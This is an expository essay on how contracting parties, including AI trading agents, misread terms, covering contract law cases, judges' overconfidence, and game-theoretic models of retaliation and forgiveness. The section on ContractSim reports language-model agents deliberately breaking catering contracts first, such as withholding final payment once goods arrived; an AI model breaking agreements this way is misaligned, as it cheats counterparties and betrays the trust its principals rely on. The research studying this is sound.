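In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026), agents agreed on how to help each other cross a board of coloured squares. In one version, the agreement stayed in ordinary English, and before each move a separate model read the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. In another, a model turned the agreement into a short structured record, which both players had to approve. Even a precise record can leave out what the parties wanted. For example, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. In each board game, the players were two copies of one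 model, and the same third model interpreted every agreement, so the experiment could not show whether agents from two developers would have interpreted an agreement differently.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* tested nine pairings of models, in which the agents negotiated catering contracts and carried them out. To detect violations, the researchers translated each contract into formal constraints and compared the agents' actions with them. They did not separately ask each agent what it thought the contract required, so an agent could count as a violator whether it broke a promise to make more money or honestly read a clause differently.

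## Whose meaning prevails in contract law

A seller agrees to deliver a parcel by Friday. The seller gives it to the carrier on Thursday, and it reaches the buyer on Monday. The seller claims to have met the deadline, but the buyer disagrees. A judge who believes both are honest has three main options. The judge can hold that no contract was formed because the two sides meant different things, hold both sides to what a reasonable person would have understood by "delivered", or enforce the meaning of the side that had no reason to know of the other's.

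Solan and colleagues point out that finding no contract always helps the party that owes something, even though it looks neutral. If a court finds that there is no policy because an insurer and a customer understood "pollution" differently, the insurer pays nothing.

### Section 20 of the Restatement

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981) is a summary of US contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It isn't law itself, but US courts often follow it. Section 20, which Open Casebook's *Formation* reprints, deals with parties who attach "materially different meanings" to their words. The outcome depends on what each side knew, or had reason to know, about the other's meaning. Suppose the seller means handover to the carrier and the buyer means receipt:

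| What the two sides knew when they agreed | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither knew or had reason to know what the other meant | No contract |
| The seller knew what the buyer meant, and the buyer did not know that the seller meant anything else | A contract for receipt by Friday |
| The seller did not know but had reason to, and the buyer had no reason to know | A contract for receipt by Friday |
| Both knew, or both had reason to know | No contract |

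The second and third rows also apply with the parties reversed, so a buyer who knew that the seller meant handover would be bound to handover. Under the second row, a seller that knows the buyer means receipt and writes "delivered by Friday" anyway owes receipt by Friday, whether or not it lied.

Section 201 applies the same test to a single term of a contract. According to Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, a meaning that both sides share always prevails. If both firms count webcams as cameras, the word "cameras" in their contract includes webcams, even if nobody else would use it that way.

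CALI's *Misunderstanding and Mistake*, a teaching text, gives an example in which Leeland has a regular collection of Pokémon cards and a gold one. Marshall knows this and thinks he is buying both, while Leeland thinks he is selling only the regular cards. The text finds no ground for blaming either of them, so there is no contract. Arguably, each had reason to ask which cards the other meant, since both knew about the two collections. There would still be no contract in that case, because section 20 gives the same result when both sides had reason to know what the other meant.

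In *The Effect of Misunderstanding on Contract Formation and Reformation Under the Restatement* (1966), Palmer objected that an early draft of the rule would produce no contract in some cases where courts should and almost certainly would find one, and a contract in others where there should be none.

### Two ships named Peerless

The best-known case on misunderstanding is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, decided by England's Court of Exchequer in 1864. The buyers had agreed to take 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay", but two ships of that name made the voyage. The seller offered the cotton from the December ship, and the buyers refused it because they had meant the October ship. Solan and colleagues note that the price of cotton had fallen between the two arrivals, so the buyers had a good reason to want to escape the contract.

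No jury decided what the buyers had meant. The seller's lawyer argued that the buyers' defence failed even if it was true. He said the ship's name mattered only if the ship sank, which would end the contract, and that an intention nobody had stated at the time was irrelevant. The judges were unconvinced, and Chief Baron Pollock compared the contract to one for wine from a particular estate when two estates have that name.

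The buyers' lawyer replied that once it appeared there were two ships, the contract was ambiguous, and the buyers could bring evidence of which one they meant. He argued that because the parties had meant different ships, there had been no agreement and so no binding contract. The judges stopped him there and ruled for the buyers without giving reasons.

Later courts supplied the reason for the decision in *Raffles*. In *Konic International Corporation v. Spokane Computer Services, Inc*, a US court summarised *Raffles* as holding that there was no contract because each party had a different ship in mind, and traced section 20 back to it. But the *Raffles* judges could have reached the same result on narrower grounds. During the argument, Baron Martin remarked that the seller was trying to impose a different contract on the buyers from the one they had made. If the buyers had bought only the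 October cotton, they were free to refuse the December cotton, and the court did not need to decide whether the seller owed them the October cotton.

Under section 20, the outcome depends on who had reason to know about the second ship, which the short report of the case does not cover. If neither side had reason to know, there was no contract. If only the seller did, it owed the buyers the October cotton. If only the buyers did, they had to take the December cotton and bear the fall in price.

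### What "chicken" covers

In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960), the federal district court in Manhattan decided a dispute over a word that one side understood more narrowly than the other.

In May 1957 a New York company agreed to sell frozen "chicken" to a Swiss company under two contracts. Each called for birds of 1½ to 2 pounds and larger birds of 2½ to 3 pounds. The larger birds turned out to be stewing chickens, which are older and tougher. The buyer sued, claiming "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying. The seller claimed it meant any chicken of the right weight and quality.

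Judge Friendly found the word ambiguous and went through the buyer's evidence:

| The buyer's argument | The weakness in it |
|---|---|
| Birds of 1½ to 2 pounds are always young, so the larger ones had to be young too | An order for apples of two sizes could be filled with two kinds of apple |
| The buyer's cables were in German but used the English word "chicken", because the German "Huhn" includes stewing chicken | The seller's officer had asked the buyer's go-between, who wanted "any kind of chickens" and confirmed that "Huhn" was meant |
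| Three witnesses testified that "chicken" meant a young bird in the poultry trade | One of them wrote "broiler" in his own orders, and another had asked the seller which kind it wanted |
| The price of 33 cents a pound was closer to the price of broilers than to the 30 cents the seller paid for stewing chickens | Broilers cost 35 to 37 cents, so the seller would have lost money on them |

The seller was also new to the poultry trade, so to hold it to a trade meaning it did not know, the buyer had to show that the meaning was so well established that anyone would have known it. The contract called for government-inspected chicken, and government regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken.

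Friendly concluded that the seller honestly believed stewing chickens would satisfy the contract, and that this belief matched an objective meaning of "chicken". He did not decide what the buyer had meant. The buyer lost because it had to prove the narrower meaning and failed to.

When trading agents disagree about a term, the side with the stricter reading will usually be the one that sues, so it will bear this burden of proof. A buyer that doesn't want webcams should therefore exclude them in the order, just as Friendly's "careful businessman" wrote "broiler" when he wanted one.

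### Judges also overestimate agreement

Friendly could look at the cables because he had decided that "chicken" was ambiguous. If a judge thinks a word is clear, US law generally bars outside evidence that would contradict its meaning, though courts differ on how much of that evidence a judge should consider before deciding whether the word is clear. The outcome can therefore depend on the judge's sense of what is clear, and Solan and colleagues tested how reliable that sense is.

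The researchers chose two insurance terms that courts had interpreted in opposite ways. In one story, workers fell ill after breathing contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, blasting at a ski resort damaged a nearby house, and the question was whether this was "earth movement". Each participant read one story, answered yes, no or can't decide, and estimated how many out of 100 people would give the same answer. The participants were 120 people queuing at a snack stand in a park, who took part in return for a two-dollar gift to charity, and 64 judges at a conference. The judges estimated how many other judges would agree with them.

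The table gives the share of people who chose each answer and, in brackets, the share that those people expected to agree with them:

| Participants and question | Yes | No | Can't decide | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 laypeople, pollution | 45.0% (60.5%) | 41.7% (63.4%) | 13.3% (38.4%) | 19.4 points |
| 60 laypeople, earth movement | 40.0% (67.4%) | 40.0% (63.1%) | 20.0% (36.5%) | 23.5 points |
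| 33 judges, pollution | 12.1% (69.5%) | 60.6% (68.8%) | 27.3% (77.2%) | 25.9 points |
| 31 judges, earth movement | 22.6% (71.0%) | 71.0% (72.5%) | 6.5% (79.0%) | 15.0 points |

The judges agreed with each other more than the laypeople did, and those in the majority estimated their support fairly well, but those in the minority overestimated theirs. Only four of 33 judges thought that pollution had caused the illness, yet on average those four expected about 70% of judges to agree with them. Any of them could have ruled that the policy plainly excluded the claim. The judges also overestimated how many laypeople would agree with them, by 16.9 points on pollution and 21.8 on earth movement.

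These are small groups, and the researchers picked the terms because they were contentious. The larger replication by Waldon and colleagues supports the main finding and adds that people's estimates of agreement only weakly follow actual agreement. When an answer was ten points more common, the estimate from people who gave it was only about two points higher. Warning people about the bias may not help much. Solan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had been told about the bias still showed it.

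The bias may help explain some odd rulings. A federal court in Kansas held that metal fragments in cattle feed were unambiguously "pollution" under a trucking company's insurance policy, although other courts limited such clauses to ordinary environmental pollution. Solan and colleagues recommend that judges treat disagreement among courts as evidence that a word is ambiguous.

Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Interpreting a Contract*, would replace the judge's intuition with a survey. Researchers would ask consumers like those bound by the contract what a term means, and the court would adopt the answer of a clear majority. Without a clear majority, the term would count as ambiguous. The park visitors split 45% to 42% on the meaning of "pollution", so that term would have been ambiguous under this method.

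### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Section 20 depends on what each party knew when it agreed, but two programs can make a contract without any person knowing about it until later. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts.

Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. The trouble developed in four steps:

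1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the orders on its exchange. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges.
2. The number of orders on the exchange dwindled.
3. Because there were so few orders, Quoine's software wrongly calculated that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
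4. B2C2's program was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had set this as a fallback price so that the program could keep running when there were too few orders to calculate one.

In 13 trades on 19 April, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause in the exchange's terms that made filled orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake.

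This was a case of mistake, which CALI defines as a belief that does not fit the facts. It was not a mismatch, because both programs meant the same thing by a price of 10 bitcoin. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. As in section 20, the outcome depends on what one side knew about the other.

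The court first decided that a contract could exist even though no person had known of it. It relied on an English case in which insurers were bound by policies that their software had issued without their knowledge.

Four of the five judges then held that the programmer's knowledge is what counts. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so they could do only what their programmers had set them up to do. The relevant period runs from when the program is written until the contract is made. If the programmer, or whoever runs the program, discovers a problem during that period and lets the program continue in order to profit from it, that knowledge counts too. The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that no one would accept his fallback price except by mistake, and whether he had set out to exploit this.

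They concluded that he had not. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would accept the price and had chosen it mainly to protect his firm if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the trades. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, but it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

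Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this test was almost impossible to meet, since nobody can foresee a particular breakdown while writing a program. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. He found the answer obvious, because Boonen had emailed the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that nobody who uses one accepts the risk of every gross error. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, and that a court should not add one afterward.

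The two approaches could lead to different results in the camera trade. Suppose the seller's programmer files webcams under "Digital Cameras" without thinking about what buyers expect. On the majority's approach, the seller has no relevant knowledge at first. But if angry customers return webcams in March and the seller leaves the program running, it knows about the problem when it accepts an order in April. On Mance's approach, even for a sale in the first week, the court would ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing twenty webcams picked for an order of digital cameras. This is only an analogy, since Quoine was about mistake and a Singapore judgment does not bind a US court.

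### Agents without a fixed program

The majority's reasoning in Quoine depends on the programs being deterministic. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when a program is not deterministic. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that "could be said to have a mind of its own".

When a seller's agent is built on a language model, the knowledge of at least three parties could count as the seller's. The engineers who trained the model knew nothing about this seller or its cameras. The employee who wrote the agent's instructions knew the business but may never have thought about webcams. The agent may have had the relevant information, for example if its log contains the note "buyer probably doesn't want webcams". If that note doesn't count as the seller's knowledge, a firm could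 avoid knowing things by leaving all its reading to an agent. If it does count, the firm may be responsible for an inference that none of its staff made or could have predicted.

Singh objected to FIPA's definitions because it is hard to establish what a program believes. A court can do this more easily than a trading partner can, because it can order the firm to hand over logs. But a log of what a model wrote does not always reliably show why the model acted.

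The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which countries can enact as their own law, avoids part of this problem. It treats an automated system's action as the action of the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. If that person could not reasonably have expected the action, the other side cannot rely on it when that side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the action was unexpected. This would help a seller whose agent offers cameras for one cent. It would help less with the parcel of webcams, where each agent did what its owner expected and the owners disagreed about what a word meant.

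Agents may also change what a firm has reason to know. A buyer in 1957 could not easily have checked how every supplier used "chicken", but an agent can search a supplier's whole catalogue in seconds and find the webcams. If both agents could have found the difference, a court might decide that both sides had reason to know of it. Under section 20 there would then be no contract. Better agents could therefore make that result more common unless they actually check.

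### Could there be a "reasonable agent"?

A court could keep asking what a reasonable person would have understood from the messages the agents exchanged. It could instead adopt a "reasonable agent" standard and ask what a competent agent of the kind used in that trade would have understood. One way to find out would be to adapt Ben-Shahar and colleagues' survey by asking a panel of models what the disputed term means, many times and in several wordings.

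The best argument for this standard is that words should mean what their intended audience takes them to mean. Courts already hold poultry dealers to the usage of the poultry trade, so a firm that sends an agent into a market of agents could be held to that market's usage. A panel is also cheap enough to run before the contract is signed, and it reveals disagreement that a single judge might miss. Arbel and Hoffman's results with hidden clauses suggest that the panel's answers would often be sensible.

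The best argument against using the meaning that models agree on is that the owners bear the losses, and that meaning may be one that neither owner intended or could have foreseen. In Arbel and Hoffman's case about the tea company's bottles, the models nearly always chose the same wrong price. A judge who relied on a panel of those models would have imposed a price the parties never agreed on. Han and Kim's tests suggest that the result could also depend on which models the court picks and how it words the question.

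A panel of models is more useful as evidence than as the standard. If the models disagree, the judge has good reason to treat the word as ambiguous and look at the negotiations. Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence, because models often share errors. It is also unclear whether models can stand in for a survey of people. In 2023, Waldon and colleagues asked a language model to predict how much people would agree on each insurance term, and it did poorly until they gave it examples of real answers. Today's models might do better.

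## How a misreading turns into conflict

A firm is unlikely to sue over one late parcel, but its agent still has to decide how to treat the other firm in the next deal. That decision can turn an honest misreading into a lasting conflict.

Suppose the camera seller and the buyer trade every week, and the buyer pays after each delivery. The seller takes "delivered by Friday" to mean handed to the carrier by Friday, and the buyer takes it to mean received by Friday. One parcel leaves on Thursday and arrives on Monday. The buyer's agent records a breach and holds back part of the payment. The seller's agent has proof that the parcel shipped on time, so it records an underpayment and delays the next order, which the buyer's agent records as a second breach.

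The argument that mismatch leads to conflict needs every one of these steps:

| Step | In the camera trade | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The readings differ | Handover against receipt | The firms define "delivered" before they sign |
| An outcome falls where the readings differ | The parcel leaves on Thursday and arrives on Monday | The carrier is never late |
| One side sees a breach | The buyer's agent marks the promise as broken | The buyer doesn't check the date or doesn't mind |
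| That side cannot tell error from bad faith | The buyer's agent knows only when the parcel arrived | The seller explains what it meant, and the buyer has reason to believe it |
| That side retaliates | The buyer holds back money | The buyer asks for a refund, lets it pass or goes elsewhere |
| The other side sees an unprovoked attack | The seller records an underpayment without a cause | The buyer gives its reason when it pays |

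Conflict is unlikely in any single deal because several things have to go wrong. If the carrier is late 30% of the time and each of the four later steps follows half the time, conflict starts in about 2% of deals. Over fifty independent deals, though, the chance of at least one conflict is about 61%. Real deals between the same two agents are correlated, since a program that retaliates against one late parcel will probably retaliate against the next, so some pairs of firms would clash early and others would never clash.

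A mismatch is harder to repair than an ordinary mistake because the seller does not know what it supposedly did wrong. A seller that forgets to ship knows why the buyer is angry and can apologise. Game theorists also distinguish implementation errors, in which a player makes a move it did not intend, from perception errors, in which a player sees the other's move wrongly. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) deals mainly with implementation errors and treats perception errors as a further problem. A mismatch works like a perception error, as does a pair of crossed messages that leaves two agents with different records of what they owe.

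### Misreadings in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of two parties who both gain from cooperation but are each tempted to cheat. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. For the camera firms, cooperating means shipping on time or paying in full.

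Tit-for-tat is a strategy for repeated play of this game: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous move. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Anatol Rapoport suggested it, and it became famous by winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes cooperate forever and each earn 3 a round.

One misreading is enough to disrupt this. Suppose the buyer mistakes the seller's cooperation for defection. The buyer defects in the next round, while the seller, which has seen no defection, cooperates. A round later, the seller copies the buyer's defection and the buyer copies the seller's cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, so each alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round.

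The next misreading can restore cooperation or make the conflict worse. If the player who just cooperated misreads the other's defection as cooperation, both cooperate again. If the player who just defected misreads the other's cooperation as defection, both defect until one of them misreads a defection as cooperation.

Now suppose that misreadings are rare, independent and equally likely in both directions. Any misreading ends a spell of mutual cooperation or mutual defection and sets the players taking turns. A misreading while they take turns leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability. In the long run, the rounds divide up like this:

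| What the players are doing | Share of rounds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/4 | 3 |
| They take turns defecting | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1/4 | 1 |

The long-run average is therefore

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

This figure does not depend on how often the players misread moves. If each player misreads one move in 10,000 instead of one in 100, every spell lasts about a hundred times longer, but the shares stay the same. Rarer misreadings only delay the damage, though the delay matters to firms that expect to trade fifty times.

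A mismatch does more harm than random error because it always works in the same direction. Suppose the seller ships every parcel on Thursday, the carrier always takes until Monday, and the buyer counts every such delivery as a defection:

| Round | Seller | Buyer | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
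| 3 and later | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |

Random errors sometimes restored cooperation when a player mistook a defection for a cooperative move. The buyer's strict definition never produces that mistake, so the two firms stay at 1.

If the carrier is late only 30% of the time, the result is the same but takes longer. The buyer's first false alarm comes after 3.3 rounds on average, and the firms then take turns defecting. Each time the seller cooperates during this period, the buyer has a 30% chance of again mistaking this for a defection, which ends cooperation for good. On average, permanent mutual defection begins after nine rounds. Agents that trade several times a day could reach that point before anyone at either firm looks at the records.

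### Why forgiveness suits random errors

Game theorists have proposed more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with some probability even after a defection.

The payoffs limit how generous a player can safely be. Let f be the probability of forgiving a defection. A partner who defects once gains 2, by earning 5 instead of 3. If it then goes back to cooperating, it loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − f. Cheating does not pay as long as

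2 ≤ 3(1 − f)

so f can be at most one third. (A partner who defects in every round would gain only if f were above one half.)

If one of two generous players with f = 1/3 defects because of a random error, they need three rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation. If errors are rare enough, their long-run average payoff is close to 3.

Forgiving strategies also do better in simulations where players make occasional mistakes. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compared a strategy of limited retaliation with a harsher one in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. As the game got longer, the limited strategy's payoff stayed fairly stable while the harsher strategy's fell steeply. Forgiveness has limits even when errors are random. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that populations were much less likely to settle on cooperation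 when errors were more common.

Forgiveness works less well when one player's definition is wrong every time. If both camera firms use tit-for-two-tats, the buyer sees two "defections" in the first two rounds, and mutual defection starts in round 5 instead of round 3.

Generous tit-for-tat does better than plain tit-for-tat but does not restore cooperation. Forgiveness does not change the buyer's definition of "delivered", so the buyer still sees a defection in every round. It forgives a third of them and so cooperates one third of the time. The seller copies the buyer's cooperation and forgives a third of its defections, so it cooperates in five rounds out of nine. The buyer then earns about 2.70 a round and the seller about 1.59. Both firms gain compared with plain tit-for-tat, but the buyer, whose reading is the odd one, gets most of the benefit.

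A persistent pattern of complaints can at least reveal a mismatch. A mismatch produces the same complaint under the same conditions, such as whenever a parcel leaves on a Thursday, while random errors should be scattered. But a seller that cheats on purpose can also produce a regular pattern.

### How often agents break contracts on purpose

ContractSim, the simulation in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, suggests that agents can't treat every apparent breach as a misunderstanding, because deliberate cheating is not very rare.

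Besides negotiating contracts, the models in ContractSim had to carry out 180 catering contracts that the researchers had generated. Each contract ran for 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. The researchers told the models to maximise their own gain and paired them with a rational conditional complier, a program that keeps the contract in the way that profits it most. Once it observes a violation, it switches permanently to its best defence against a cheat, which in this game is to stop paying or delivering.

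The models broke the contract first in these shares of games:

| Model | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had all the food. One Claude supplier stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the breaches.

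The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' reasoning and sort their first violations by cause. On average across the three models, 94% of the customers' violations were deliberate and 6% came from misreading the contract, so a partner that assumed bad faith would usually have been right about the customers. For suppliers, 56% were deliberate, 36% were planning failures and 9% were misreadings. These shares are rough because Claude labeled each violation in a single pass, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 violations as a customer had no usable reasoning to classify.

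Telling the models not to break the contract first, or giving them incentives such as the prospect of repeated dealings, cut the rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less. A trading partner can't see the other firm's instructions, so it can't easily tell which kind of agent it faces.

How an agent should interpret a late parcel depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that, by the buyer's interpretation of the deadline, 30% of honest sellers' parcels and all of cheating sellers' parcels arrive late. If sellers cheat in 5% of deals, 85% of late parcels come from honest sellers. If they cheat in 40% of deals, only 31% do. A late parcel would therefore justify a friendly question in the first case and a suspension of payments in the second.

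ContractSim also shows why agents retaliate, since retaliation reduced customers' losses when a supplier cheated and cost them almost nothing otherwise. Customers started with 200 dollars. Against a supplier that delivered nothing, a customer program that always paid finished with 55 dollars on average, while the conditional complier finished with 144. Against a supplier that tried to keep the contract, the two finished with about 343 and 344 dollars.

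Permanent retaliation did little harm because honest partners rarely appeared to cheat. When two conditional compliers traded with each other, the supplier fell short in 2.8% of games, and the customer stopped paying every time. The customer could see that food was missing but not the supplier's prices, spoilage or lost ingredients. ContractSim allowed no messages after the agreement, so the supplier could not explain. These programs also worked from the same formal version of the contract. Two agents with different readings of "delivered" would see false breaches more often, so permanent retaliation would do more harm.

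### Feigned misunderstanding and deliberate ambiguity

If buyers forgive honest misreadings, a dishonest seller has a reason to claim one. A seller that ships late to save money can say it took "delivered" to mean handover. The limit on generosity applies to such excuses too, and with the payoffs above, a buyer that accepts more than one in three makes occasional cheating profitable.

A buyer can check whether the seller applied the same reading when doing so cost the seller money. Suppose the seller also buys lenses, and last month it refused to pay its own supplier for a parcel that left on time but arrived late. Its claim that "delivered" means handover is then hard to believe. Statements made before the dispute are also better evidence than those made afterwards. The cotton buyers in *Raffles* may have been honest about which ship they meant, but they specified it only after the price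 had fallen.

An agent should also accept a misreading as an excuse only once for each term. After the buyer and seller have explained to each other what they mean by "delivered", the seller can no longer claim not to know the buyer's meaning. A buyer that records these explanations could forgive the first late parcel but count later ones as delivered only when it receives them. This fails if the seller can return under a new name or claim to misunderstand many other terms.

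Sometimes the dishonesty begins before the contract. Suppose a courier that guarantees arrival by Friday costs the seller 40 euros more than an ordinary carrier. The seller knows that the buyer takes "delivered" to mean "received", but writes "delivered by Friday", charges for guaranteed arrival and uses the ordinary carrier. It saves 40 euros on every deal and faces a dispute in 30% of them, so it profits as long as the average dispute costs it less than 133 euros. Section 20 of the Restatement would entitle an unsuspecting buyer to receipt by Friday, but the buyer would have to prove what the seller knew, which may cost more than the delay.

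Parties can also leave a term ambiguous on purpose without trying to deceive each other. A buyer and a seller may write "prompt delivery" because agreeing on what happens in every flood, strike and holiday would cost more than it is worth. *Evaluating Rational Contracting* cites work by Albert Choi and George Triantis on strategic vagueness in corporate acquisitions. If both parties know that the term is open, neither has a false belief about what they agreed, but if only the seller knows, it is exploiting the buyer's mistake.

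### How expected disputes make contracts less valuable

Mismatch can do harm even without a dispute, because parties may avoid useful contracts that they fear will cause one. *Lost in Translation* (Grant, Kline and Quiggin, 2006) presents an economic model of this effect that covers only honest misunderstandings, not cheating.

Their example is a bet on a card. Rowena sees only the top half and Colin only the bottom half. Some cards are white or black throughout, while others shade through grey from one colour to the other. Rowena has an income of 1 if she sees white and 0 if she sees black. Colin has the opposite, with 1 for black and 0 for white. Both dislike risk, so they agree that Rowena will pay Colin ½ if the card is white and that Colin will pay Rowena ½ if it is black. On plain cards, this gives each of them ½ for certain. On mixed cards, they disagree about what the card is:

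| Top | Bottom | What Rowena thinks | What Colin thinks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | She owes ½ | Rowena owes ½ | Payment |
| Black | Black | Colin owes ½ | He owes ½ | Payment |
| Black | White | Colin owes ½ | Rowena owes ½ | Dispute |
| White | Black | She owes ½ | He owes ½ | They settle amicably |

Grant and colleagues assume that a dispute costs more the further apart the two claims are. Rowena and Colin can narrow that gap by agreeing on smaller payments, but this leaves them with more risk. They can also avoid the gap by having no contract.

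Let q be the probability of a mixed card, and let c be the cost to each party, at the start, of widening the gap between their claims by one unit. Let u′(0) be the value of a little extra income to someone who has nothing, and u′(1) its value to someone who has 1. They sign no contract if

½ × (u′(0) − u′(1)) / u′(0) < q / (1 − q) × (c − ½)

The left side measures the benefit of starting to share risk, and the right side measures the expected cost of disputes. The left side is larger for people who dislike risk more, so they are more willing to sign. People are less willing to sign when there are more mixed cards or when disputes cost more.

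To see the size of the effect, suppose that extra income loses half its value, at an even rate, as income rises from 0 to 1, and that a dispute costs each party the full gap between their claims. The best contract then covers less of the risk as mixed cards become more common:

| Share of mixed cards | Best payment, as a share of ½ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 33% or more | No contract |

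Only half of the mixed cards cause a dispute. When 20% of the cards are mixed, one deal in ten ends in a dispute, yet the parties give up more than half of the payment.

An outside observer who can see whole cards can make these calculations, but Rowena and Colin have no description of a mixed card, so they cannot work out how likely one is. They may know from experience that contracts sometimes end in disputes, but they have to guess how much caution is sensible. Grant and colleagues prove that, when the two parties are in symmetrical positions, parties who dislike this kind of uncertainty may choose a worse contract than the observer would recommend. The most cautious parties use only terms they are sure both understand the same way. In the card example no such term exists, so they would sign nothing.

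The 2006 paper was a preliminary draft. A published version, *Differential awareness, ambiguity, and incomplete contracts* (Grant, Kline and Quiggin, 2012), reaches the same broad conclusion that parties may prefer simpler and less ambiguous contracts when they expect disputes. *A matter of interpretation* (Grant, Kline and Quiggin, 2012) applies the idea to liquidated damages, a fixed sum that a party pays if it fails to perform. Parties who strongly dislike ambiguity prefer a fixed sum to more detailed terms that would share the risk better, while parties who mind ambiguity less choose the detailed terms.

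A camera buyer might accept 50 euros for any late parcel instead of compensation for its actual losses, which avoids an argument about the size of those losses. But if the two agents read "delivered" differently, they can still argue about whether the seller owes the 50 euros.

Fear of disputes does not always stop people from signing ambiguous contracts. In a related working paper, Grant, Kline and Quiggin conclude that people who dislike risk will sign them to share it. All of this is theory, with no data on how many contracts firms simplify or abandon because they expect to misunderstand each other.

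### Agents that understand each other and still disagree

Agents can also end up punishing each other when they agree on what every word means. Suppose two firms can choose between monthly bulk deliveries, worth 10 to the seller and 4 to the buyer, and weekly deliveries, worth 5 to the seller and 6 to the buyer. Either plan is better for both firms than no deal. The firms' agents come from different developers, who trained them to follow different but reasonable principles. The seller's agent prefers the plan with the larger total value, which is bulk deliveries. The buyer's agent prefers the plan that is best for whichever party gains least, which is weekly deliveries.

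Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement. They trained agents separately and then paired them in games with several good outcomes that favoured different players. Agents cooperated slightly less well with an unfamiliar partner trained on the same principle than with their own training partner, and did much worse with one trained on a different principle. In a coin-collecting game, agents using a version of tit-for-tat punished some of their partners' moves as defections, although the partners were following an impartial principle of their own.

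Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. Before punishing a partner, the agent checked whether another principle on its list would explain the partner's behaviour. If one did, the agent picked again at random from its list. Cooperation failed only when the two lists shared no principle. But flexible agents were easy to exploit. An agent that would accept either of two principles ended up following the one its inflexible partner insisted on.

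In their experiments, Stastny and colleagues assumed that both agents had the same correct model of the game, including each other's payoffs. They left disagreements about beliefs and models of the world, which are closer to a mismatch in meaning, for future research. Firms can tell a mismatch from a normative disagreement by spelling out their terms. If they replace "delivered" with "received at the buyer's warehouse" and the argument ends, the problem was a mismatch. If they agree on every definition and still want different delivery plans, the disagreement is normative. A mismatch can also lead to a normative disagreement, as when two firms discover that they meant different things by "delivered" and then argue over who should bear the cost.

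The check before punishment could be adapted to mismatch. A buyer's agent could keep a list of reasonable readings of "delivered" and, before it retaliates, check whether the seller kept the promise under any of them. It would recognise that the Monday parcel may have been handed over by Friday. But if it accepted handover every time, the seller would get its preferred reading in every deal without giving anything in return. The agent would do better to use the list to decide when to ask a question, and then settle on one reading for later orders.

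### When a misreading stays cheap

Most traders can talk, return goods and find another partner, none of which players in the prisoner's dilemma can do. The buyer's agent can send one message asking why the parcel is late, and the seller's reply may settle the matter. If twenty webcams arrive, the buyer can return them for a refund, and the firms lose some postage and a few days. Both firms usually care more about continuing to trade than about winning the dispute.

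Leaving also limits the loss. A seller that leaves after the buyer's first defection loses 3 points once, earning 0 instead of 3. If it can earn more than 1 point a round with someone else, it has no reason to stay in mutual defection.

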